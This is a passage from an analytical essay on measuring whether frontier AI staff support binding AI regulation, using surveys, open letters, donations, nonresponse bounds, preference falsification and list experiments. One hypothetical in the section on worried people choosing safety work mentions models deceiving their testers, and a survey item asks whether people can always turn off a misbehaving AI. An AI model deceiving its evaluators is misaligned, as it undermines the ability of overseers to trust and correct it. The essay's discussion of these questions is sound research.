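| Sees AI as a risk | Sees AI as an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| Answered three questions about AI correctly | Got at least one wrong | +0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Left-wing | Centre | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Right-wing | Centre | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| High trust in government | Low trust | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
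| High trust in technology firms | Low trust | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 | 0.49 to 0.76 |

The difference for perceived risk is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. But support did not rise steadily with perceived risk, because people in the middle of the scale were less supportive than those who saw AI as an opportunity. All the characteristics together explained only 15% of the variation in support. This part of the study was also exploratory, as Lundgren and Tallberg had not registered their predictions in advance.

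If anything, people who trusted technology firms were slightly more supportive of regulation, which doesn't fit the idea that people want it mainly because they distrust the companies. However, the question did not specify who would do the regulating, so someone who wanted firms to regulate themselves could also have agreed.

In a second part of the survey, respondents chose between pairs of proposals that differed in their goal (safety or innovation), who would develop the rules (government or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its goal was safety rather than innovation, but only about three points more likely if government rather than technology firms would develop the rules.

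People who saw AI as risky put more weight on safety, but their view of the risk made little difference to whether they wanted the government to develop the rules. That preference was stronger among people who trusted the government and weaker among people who trusted technology firms. If AI staff are similar, seeing AI as risky would predict whether they want more caution, and trust would help predict whether they want the government to impose it. A researcher who sees AI as risky but distrusts the government might prefer a scheme that the companies run together.

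However, AI staff may well differ from the public. One of the three quiz questions tested whether people recognised Anthropic as an AI company, so nearly every employee of a frontier AI company would count as knowledgeable, and this measure could not explain why they disagree with each other. Most are also well educated and well paid. In the survey, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than people with none of these, by 8.5 percentage points, but favoured government over technology firms more strongly, by 8.6 points.

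Self-interest also mattered in the survey. People who expected AI to affect them badly put more weight on safety, but occupation made no clear difference to general support for regulation. Few respondents can have owned millions of dollars in AI shares, so the survey cannot show whether fear of AI would still predict support among people who own that much.

### Founders who favoured higher taxes but opposed regulation

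Most AI staff who donate to politicians give to Democrats, who usually favour regulation more than Republicans do, but an older survey suggests that party is a poor guide to views on regulation in the technology industry. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies, with a response rate of 16%. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton for president, and 76% supported higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000, but their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of policies, 60% wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors.

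Founders could oppose regulation simply because it costs their companies money, so Broockman and colleagues looked for cases where founders had nothing to gain. They asked a random half of respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% said Uber's increases were fair and 96% said the florists' were, while 61% of Democrats in the general public thought the florists' increases were unfair. Founders seem to defend markets in general, not only their own industry.

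They also found that founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, by about eight points on a 100-point scale. The gap was only about one point wider for three technology products or services, such as drones and self-driving cars, and that difference could easily be chance.

The third test used Stanford students, who mostly had no company to protect yet. Among computer science students, 57% chose the founders' favourite combination of taxes and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Broockman and colleagues admit that the computer science students could already have been thinking of their future businesses, but that would not explain why they wanted to tax the wealthy.

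These tests are good evidence that general beliefs about markets influence views on regulation. They don't rule out self-interest, since a founder might also fear that strict rules in one industry would spread to others. Founders also differ from employees. For example, 82% of the founders wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, which an engineer who doesn't manage anyone might well oppose.

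The survey mostly asked about things like taxi fares and employment, not about a technology that might kill large numbers of people. Founders' agreement that regulation does more harm than good was also half a point lower on a four-point scale when the question named the financial industry instead of business in general. An AI engineer could similarly dislike most regulation but make an exception for AI because they think it is unusually dangerous.

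### Experts' fears and when they want AGI

No known survey links frontier staff's estimates of catastrophe risk to their support for a particular law. Field's survey of AI experts in general comes closest. He asked 111 of them about both the risks and when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

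Experts who thought the risk of catastrophe was overstated tended to want AGI sooner. Experts also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. However, someone could want AGI later without wanting a law, since companies could delay it themselves. Field did not ask about shareholdings, so his results cannot show whether beliefs predict support better than financial interest does.

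Beliefs about catastrophe differed strongly between jobs in the survey. On the same five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But people in industry agreed even less than safety researchers did that safety work often wastes time, so their scepticism about catastrophe did not mean they were hostile to such work.

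These averages come from very few people. Only 10% of the experts Field contacted replied. His published percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their job, including eight safety researchers and 14 people who worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

### The reasons signers gave

Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" gave very different reasons in their public comments. In akrolsmir's copy, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

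Others wanted to keep the option of a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI could do more harm than good, but he preferred a careful plan to an improvised response in a crisis. In statements that thezvi quotes, Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping AI and promised to fight any "bureaucratic hell" of endless approvals.

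Some signers were more concerned about who would be in charge. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many pause proposals would put AI in too few hands. Prakash Murugesan of Meta did not want to trust any single private company with the necessary safeguards. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and thought any slowdown would have to be international and enforceable.

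The two employees who most clearly called for binding rules did not mention extinction. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic cited risks to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated what the best models can do in cybersecurity, but still wanted governments to pass laws to protect hospitals and schools from AI-driven attacks. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that human survival depended on slowing the race, but he asked for coordination and did not mention a law. Fear of extinction may therefore be a poor predictor of support for binding rules if concern about more ordinary harms also leads people to want them.

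The comments cannot show which beliefs predict support, because everyone who wrote one had already signed. Anyone who did not sign because they thought AI was safe or government action was useless would be missing.

### When worried people choose safety work

Support could differ widely between teams simply because people who are worried about AI risk tend to choose safety work. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 people on product teams, and that in every team, 80% of worried employees and 30% of the others support a law requiring audits.

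| Team | Worried | Not worried | Supporters of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80 | 20 | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Product | 180 | 720 | 360 of 900 (40%) |

The team people work on predicts their support well here, with a gap of 30 percentage points between safety and product staff, even though the job changes nobody's mind. A researcher could discover this by comparing only the worried staff on each team, because the gap between them would disappear.

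The same comparison can also be misleading. Suppose everyone had joined the company with similar views, and safety researchers became worried only after watching models deceive their testers. The table would look the same, and the gap in support between equally worried people would again disappear, but this time the job would have caused the extra support by causing the worry. A single survey of current beliefs cannot distinguish these two histories, however many questions it includes.

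### When beliefs follow the pay cheque

Defenders of the self-interest explanation can argue that beliefs about risk are themselves a product of self-interest. People who are paid to build a technology have a reason to think it is safe, because believing that their work endangers everyone is unpleasant and leaving the job would cost them money. If so, beliefs would predict support well in a survey even though self-interest had shaped them.

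Field's results offer little support for this. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think that the risks were overstated, but with so few respondents, a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from the experiment in which using ChatGPT made British adults less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity, since the researchers randomly chose who used it. The users may have begun to play down the risks of something that benefited them, or they may simply have learned that the 2023 version was fairly harmless.

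Self-interest could also explain why some people worry about AI. A safety researcher's job depends on others taking the danger seriously, and an executive who calls AI dangerously powerful may attract investors. If self-interest can explain both worry and confidence, the explanation can't be tested unless its defenders predict beforehand who will hold which belief.

Staff who train the most capable models have a financial reason to think AI is safe, because a slowdown would threaten both their shares and the value of their skills. Yet Clyde, who does this work at OpenAI, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, both signed the letter. Joseph wrote in a comment on the letter that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, and he is also one of Public First's large donors. These two show that pay does not always determine beliefs, but their colleagues who never signed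 may be more confident that AI is safe.

### Data that could separate beliefs from interests

In the most useful study, independent researchers would ask people with job offers how dangerous they think AI is and which rules they support, before they start work and again after six months and a year. The researchers would compare them with people who turned down similar offers. If worried people choose safety work, staff on safety teams should already be more worried than other staff on their first day. If pay changes beliefs, people who accepted should become less worried than those who declined, especially if their shares rise sharply in value.

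Researchers could also test whether self-interest shapes beliefs by recording staff's estimates of AI risk before and after a large rise in their company's share price that had nothing to do with AI safety. If it does, employees with the most shares should lower their estimates the most.

Researchers could run an experiment like the one with florists on AI staff, asking half of them about compulsory outside audits of AI developers and the other half about the same audits for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. They would ask engineers with no stake in AI the same questions. If AI staff supported audits of the virus laboratories as much as the other engineers did, but supported audits of AI developers much less, self-interest would be a plausible reason. The researchers would also have to ask how dangerous people think each activity is, since AI staff might honestly consider AI the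 safer of the two. Changing who does the audits, for example from a federal agency to an international scientific body, would show how much support depends on trust in the auditor.

A survey comparing beliefs with self-interest should measure how much staff think a law would reduce the danger, as well as how large they think the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% but thinks laws are useless has no safety reason to support one. The survey should measure shareholdings just as carefully. If it measured beliefs precisely but recorded only whether a person owned any shares, beliefs would probably look like the better predictor even if money mattered just as much.

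## How far can surveys, signatures and donations be trusted, and do they agree?

In open letters and donation records, frontier AI staff who want more restraint easily outnumber those who want less. Surveys show the same pattern less clearly, because opinion splits when the question is about a particular rule. None of this evidence shows what share of staff want a binding law.

| | Surveys and interviews | Open letters | Donations |
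|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person | A few minutes | Possible trouble at work | Money, and a place on a public list |
| Privacy | Usually anonymous, or published only as totals | Signers can withhold their names, but usually not their employer | Name and employer are public once gifts reach $200 |
| How specific is the rule? | Rarely a particular law | Anything from a named bill to "governance tools" | Gifts go to a candidate or group, not a rule |
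| Share of staff covered | Unknown, probably tiny | About 4% for the largest letter | About 1% at Anthropic for Bores and Wiener |
| Likely bias | Too much support, if worried people answer more readily | Too few supporters, and misleading gaps between companies whose leaders disagree | Too few supporters, and too much weight on rich, well-connected staff |

The percentages are lower for actions that demand more of people. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, 98% of experts wanted outside audits. About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed "Pacing the Frontier", based on the headcounts that thezvi reproduces, and about 1% of Anthropic's staff donated to Bores or Wiener. The survey, the letter and the campaigns involved different people and different requests, so these figures don't show that support disappears when it takes more than answering a survey.

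Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment is a better guide to how much support falls when people have to act, because it compared what people said they would do with what the same people did. About 43% said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. If AI staff behaved the same way, a petition signed by 4% of them would suggest that more than half were willing in principle (4 × 43 ÷ 3 = 57). The true figure could be much lower, because a colleague asking for a signature is harder to ignore than a link in a survey.

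Letters and donations both indicate that Anthropic's staff are more active than OpenAI's, but they aren't independent evidence because some people appear in both. Seven people gave most of the political money from Anthropic's staff, and at least five of them (Dario Amodei, Nicholas Joseph, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Daniel Ziegler) are also on akrolsmir's list of signers. The list also includes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Kate Woolverton of Google, who both gave six-figure sums, and Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic. Counting the letter, the large gifts and the resignation as three separate signs of staff opinion would count some people twice. But the letter had over 1,100 signers at launch, far more than the number of known donors to Bores and Wiener, so it reached beyond that group.

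The sources differ most in how much policy detail they cover. Field and colleagues' interviewees argued about whether fixed limits on AI could work, while the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could agree on a text that named no limit. Donors helped the legislators who wrote two state laws without having to say which parts of those laws they liked.

### What the people who didn't answer might think

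Suppose 20% of a company's staff answer a survey and 80% of those favour a law. The supporters who answered make up

0.20 × 0.80 = 16%

of all staff. If nobody else favours the law, total support is 16%. If everybody else does, it is 16% + 80% = 96%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, explain that the width of this range always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 80 percentage points. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same.

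Dominitz and Manski illustrate the problem of nonresponse with a New York Times/Siena College election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. They reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, which covers only the random error from choosing whom to call. Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a margin of about 49 points without any assumptions about the people who did not respond.

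Election polls rarely miss by anything like that much, so the worst case is not a forecast. But pollsters can learn how far off their polls tend to be by comparing past ones with election results. AI staff never vote on regulation, so nobody can check a survey of them this way. Pollsters also give more weight to groups that answer too rarely, which works only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. Without published team sizes, researchers could not easily weight AI staff's answers by team.

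Assumptions about the silent 80% narrow the range, and readers can judge for themselves which ones are believable.

| Assumed support among those who did not answer | Support among all staff |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 16% to 96% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 40% to 72% |
| Within 20 points of those who answered | 64% to 96% |
| The same as those who answered | 80% |

A high response rate can also show majority support without assumptions about non-respondents. If 80% of respondents favour a law, a response rate above 62.5% proves that most staff do, because 0.625 × 0.80 = 50%. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, about 50 of the 92 invited experts (54%) said they wanted audits, which is a majority of those invited whatever the others thought. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents wanted review of risky research before publication, but the response rate was 17%, so support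 among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10% to 93%.

Nonresponse can also distort the results for one question in a survey while barely affecting another. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) presents a method for cases where people's willingness to respond depends on what they would have answered. Applied to a large American survey from 2024, the correction noticeably changed the results on life satisfaction but hardly changed those on how the economy had done. Among AI staff, the distortion is likely to be large for opinions about regulation, because a researcher who fears AI has more reason to answer a safety group's survey than a salesperson who thinks the fears are silly.

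The worst-case range is even wider for a letter. If 4% of staff sign, support for its request could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, because those who didn't sign don't necessarily oppose it. Some never saw the letter, some never sign anything, and some wanted a stronger text.

The share who sign depends on how many people agree and on how many of those are willing to sign:

share who sign = share who agree × share of those who sign.

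Based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's signed "Pacing the Frontier". The gap could come entirely from a difference in willingness to sign, even if the same share of staff at each company agreed with it. For example, if 60% agreed at each company, 16.3% of those who agreed would have signed at Anthropic (0.60 × 0.163 = 9.8%) and 5.5% at OpenAI (0.60 × 0.055 = 3.3%).

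### Hiding support and pretending to have it

Even people who answer may misstate their views under social or professional pressure. This is called preference falsification. Staff may hide support for a law their leaders oppose, or feign support for one their leaders favour.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions all hold. They must have in mind someone who might care about the answer, such as an employer. They must think this person could find out what they said. They must think they know which answer the person prefers. And they must expect to be harmed in some way if they give a different one.

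A letter with named signers can easily meet all four conditions. In 2024, OpenAI employees knew that the company opposed SB 1047 and could see who had signed the statement supporting it. At Anthropic in December 2026, the pressure would be to support regulation, because the chief executive wants the government to be able to halt dangerous models. An anonymous survey that staff trust removes the second condition, so the pressure should have little effect.

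Blair and colleagues estimated the usual size of these distortions by comparing direct questions with a more private way of asking, in studies from 1984 to 2017. The difference was typically below ten percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. It was larger for support for authoritarian governments, which people overstated by an average of 14.2 points in 21 studies, according to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. AI companies cannot jail anyone, so fear should distort their staff's answers less than it does under an authoritarian government. But even a ten-point bias would matter a great deal when comparing companies.

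Suppose two companies have the same number of staff, and 60% at each truly favour a law.

| | Leaders favour the law | Leaders oppose the law |
|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 60% |
| False answers | A quarter of opponents claim to support it | A sixth of supporters claim to oppose it |
| Support in the survey | 70% | 50% |

A survey of both companies together would correctly find 60% support, but it would also find a false 20-point gap between them. The gap would reflect only a difference in what staff are willing to admit, yet a researcher would conclude that employer strongly predicts support for regulation.

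Leaders can also change their minds. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. If some of its staff had hidden their support for regulation in 2024 and others had feigned it in 2026, surveys in those years would have shown support rising even if nobody's opinion had changed.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. It warns that employees may similarly withhold or alter what they tell the reviewers. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, think that speaking up will change nothing, or want to protect their pay. They may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing.

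Homewood and colleagues take these reasons mostly from research on other industries, so they are predictions about AI staff. Some should apply less to a survey about laws. An opinion about a bill reveals no company secret, although the reason for it might, if an employee wants stricter rules because of an undisclosed incident. The wish to protect pay could apply more strongly. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when the whole group stood to gain, and suggest that a higher company valuation could be a similar shared reward. After Anthropic's listing, an employee who speaks against the company may feel they are putting their colleagues' money at risk as well as their own.

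Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff believe to be anonymous, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover.

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation. The surveys may understate this fear, because the most frightened employees are the least likely to answer.

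### Checking who is answering without learning their names

Anonymity encourages honest answers but makes it harder to keep out people who do not work at an AI company. AIWI promises to run its survey without tracking IP addresses or collecting metadata. It tries to detect impostors by asking insider trivia, controlling how it recruits people, removing contradictory answers and watching how respondents move through the form. The last of these checks requires metadata, which is hard to reconcile with AIWI's promise.

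These checks should catch a stranger who fills in the form for fun, but they would be much less likely to catch a former employee, who knows the trivia, or a current employee who answers more than once from home.

A study of support for regulation also needs to record each employee's team, rank, hiring year and shareholdings, and these details can identify people who never give their names. In a company of 5,000 with 20 teams, five ranks and four possible hiring years, there are 400 combinations, with an average of 12.5 people in each. If the survey also sorts shareholdings into five bands, there are 2,000 combinations, with an average of 2.5 people in each. Many employees would then be the only person with their combination, and a manager who saw the data could recognise them.

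Splitting the work between two organisations would help keep respondents anonymous. One could check a payslip or staff badge and give the employee a random code, while the other ran the survey and saw only the codes. Neither could connect an answer with a name unless they combined their records. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature would protect respondents even then, because the first organisation would approve each code without seeing it. The researchers could also keep the raw data private and publish no results for groups of fewer than ten.

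Some companies might resist surveys of their staff. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. Researchers would therefore do better to recruit staff outside work, for example at conferences, than to depend on a company's permission or email system.

### Hiding an answer inside a count

Respondents who distrust every promise of anonymity may still answer honestly in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researchers. Everyone reads a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. A control group might see four:

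- My company should allow more remote work.
- The United States should issue more visas to skilled workers.
- All scientific journals should be free to read.
- City centres should ban private cars.

A second group, chosen at random, sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "A government agency should be able to halt the release of a dangerous AI model." If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second group with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 must come from the fifth statement, so about 60% support the power to halt. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "three" is among them.

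The protection fails for someone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals their view on each one. Blair and colleagues therefore suggest mixing popular statements with unpopular ones, so that few people agree with the whole list.

A survey of 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying in the 2007 election illustrates the method. Direct questions and the list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for a party because of the money. People can be embarrassed about one part of a subject but not another. AI staff might similarly be open about wanting incident reports but secretive about wanting a power to halt their company's models.

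A list experiment protects respondents' privacy but needs a much larger sample. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and opinions on the other statements, about remote work and car bans, add noise to the result. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000. With 1,000 people, it is more accurate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 percentage points. By the same formula, the threshold with 500 people is about eight points, so a direct question would probably be more accurate for most realistic surveys of AI staff.

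Researchers can roughly halve the variance of a list experiment's estimate by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one. Even so, they would struggle to show whether AI staff falsify their answers at all. Blair and colleagues find that with 1,000 people and a single list, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting bias only if it exceeds 16 points, which is more than the average distortion in the studies of authoritarian governments.

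List experiments also work badly when one group hides a view that another group feigns. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (Hatz and Randahl, 2024) uses the example of claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. A Democrat who believes the claims may hide it, while a Republican who doubts them may pretend to believe them. In computer simulations of such cases, the two distortions partly cancelled out, so the estimated bias was too close to zero. A standard check that compares list answers with direct ones also wrongly indicated that the experiment had failed. The errors grew when the two groups differed more in size.

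Staff at companies whose leaders disagree about a law may also hide different views. Hatz and Randahl recommend predicting which groups will hide which views, then analysing each group separately. That is good advice for a national survey, but few AI companies have enough staff for separate analyses. Better verification and stronger anonymity would probably improve a survey of AI staff more than a list experiment would.

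### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would survey staff at several companies whose leaders hold different views, and use codes that prove employment without revealing names. It would ask about concrete legal provisions, most simply by showing each person two possible laws at a time, with randomly chosen features, and asking which they prefer.

| Feature | Possible versions |
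|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, or 15 days |
| Independent audit | None, or every year |
| Power to halt a model | None, with a judge's approval, or by an agency alone |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million, or $10 million |
| State AI laws | Remain in force, or lapse |
| Who must comply | Only the largest developers, or every developer |

These versions can be combined into 96 different laws. Because the features vary at random, the researchers could measure how much each one changes people's choices. If staff chose laws with yearly audits 58% of the time and laws without them 42% of the time, audits would make a law more attractive on average across the other features.

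The survey should also ask whether each law would be better than no new law, because otherwise someone who opposes all regulation would look like a supporter of the milder option. The researchers should also avoid treating one person's answers as independent observations, a mistake Schuett and colleagues appear to have made.

The survey would then record the characteristics that might predict support:

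- shares, separated into unvested, locked up, free to sell and already sold, with their share of the person's wealth
- team, function and rank
- hiring date and previous AI employers
- job offers in the past year, and the pay in the best one
- how dangerous the person thinks AI is, and how much they expect each law to help

The job offers employees have received are better evidence that they could work elsewhere than their own guesses about how easily they could find a job. But employees who like their jobs may turn recruiters away before getting an offer, so the survey should also ask whether recruiters have contacted them.

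Repeat interviews around a stock market listing could help show whether shares change opinions. It is too late to interview Anthropic's staff before their company's listing. OpenAI may list in 2027, so researchers could interview its staff before the listing, shortly after it, and again once they are free to sell. Google DeepMind's staff would make a useful comparison, because their shares already trade. Suppose support for a law fell from 60% to 52% at OpenAI while it fell from 58% to 55% at DeepMind. The listing might then account for about five points:

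(52 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −5.

This comparison works only if nothing else, such as a safety incident at OpenAI, affected the two companies differently in the same months. The researchers would also have to keep people who resign in the study. If the strongest supporters of regulation sold their shares, resigned and dropped out, support would appear to fall even if no one had changed their mind.

Such a survey would still measure only what people say, so the researchers could also give each respondent $100 to divide privately between a group that campaigns for AI laws and one that campaigns against them. Comparing these donations with the same people's survey answers and public signatures would show much more about how the personal risk of speaking out deters staff than comparing different people in different years. The donations would be at least somewhat better evidence than stated opinions,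 though $100 means little to someone with $10 million in shares.

### How many people would have to answer?

Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of another favour a law. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a survey needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 385

people in each group. The first bracket reflects how certain the researchers want to be, the second how much individual opinions vary, and the last the size of the gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people.

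| Support in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |

If 20% of staff respond, researchers would have to invite 3,850 people to get 385 answers from each of two groups. A list experiment would need about 5,250 answers from each group, or 10,500 in total, roughly twice the number of people who work at Anthropic.

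Studying several characteristics requires a larger sample. If researchers test six that make no difference, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear to matter. A stricter threshold for statistical significance corrects for this, but it raises the number of people needed per group from 385 to about 590. Separating the effects of correlated characteristics, such as hiring date and shareholdings at Anthropic, requires even more people. If those two had a correlation of 0.8, measuring the effect of one while holding the other constant would take about 2.8 times as many.

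Interviewing the same staff twice requires fewer people than surveying a new sample each time, because researchers can compare each person's two answers. If 14% of staff turned against a law between interviews and 4% turned in favour, support would fall by ten percentage points, and interviewing about 140 people twice would be enough to detect the fall. If a third of them dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 210.

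The figure of 385 answers applies to samples from a much larger group than a safety team of 50. If all 50 people answered honestly, the researchers would know what the team thought. If only 20 answered and 14 of them favoured a law, support on the team could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, so persuading the other 30 to take part would help more than any statistical correction.

Combining safety teams of 80 people from each of five companies would give 400 people, just enough to compare safety staff with product staff if nearly everyone answered. That sample could show a difference between safety staff at Anthropic and those at Meta only if the difference was very large. Publishing results for a single small team could also reveal its members' views, even if codes or encryption protected their individual responses. If all 50 people on a team gave the same answer, their manager would know what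 each of them thinks.
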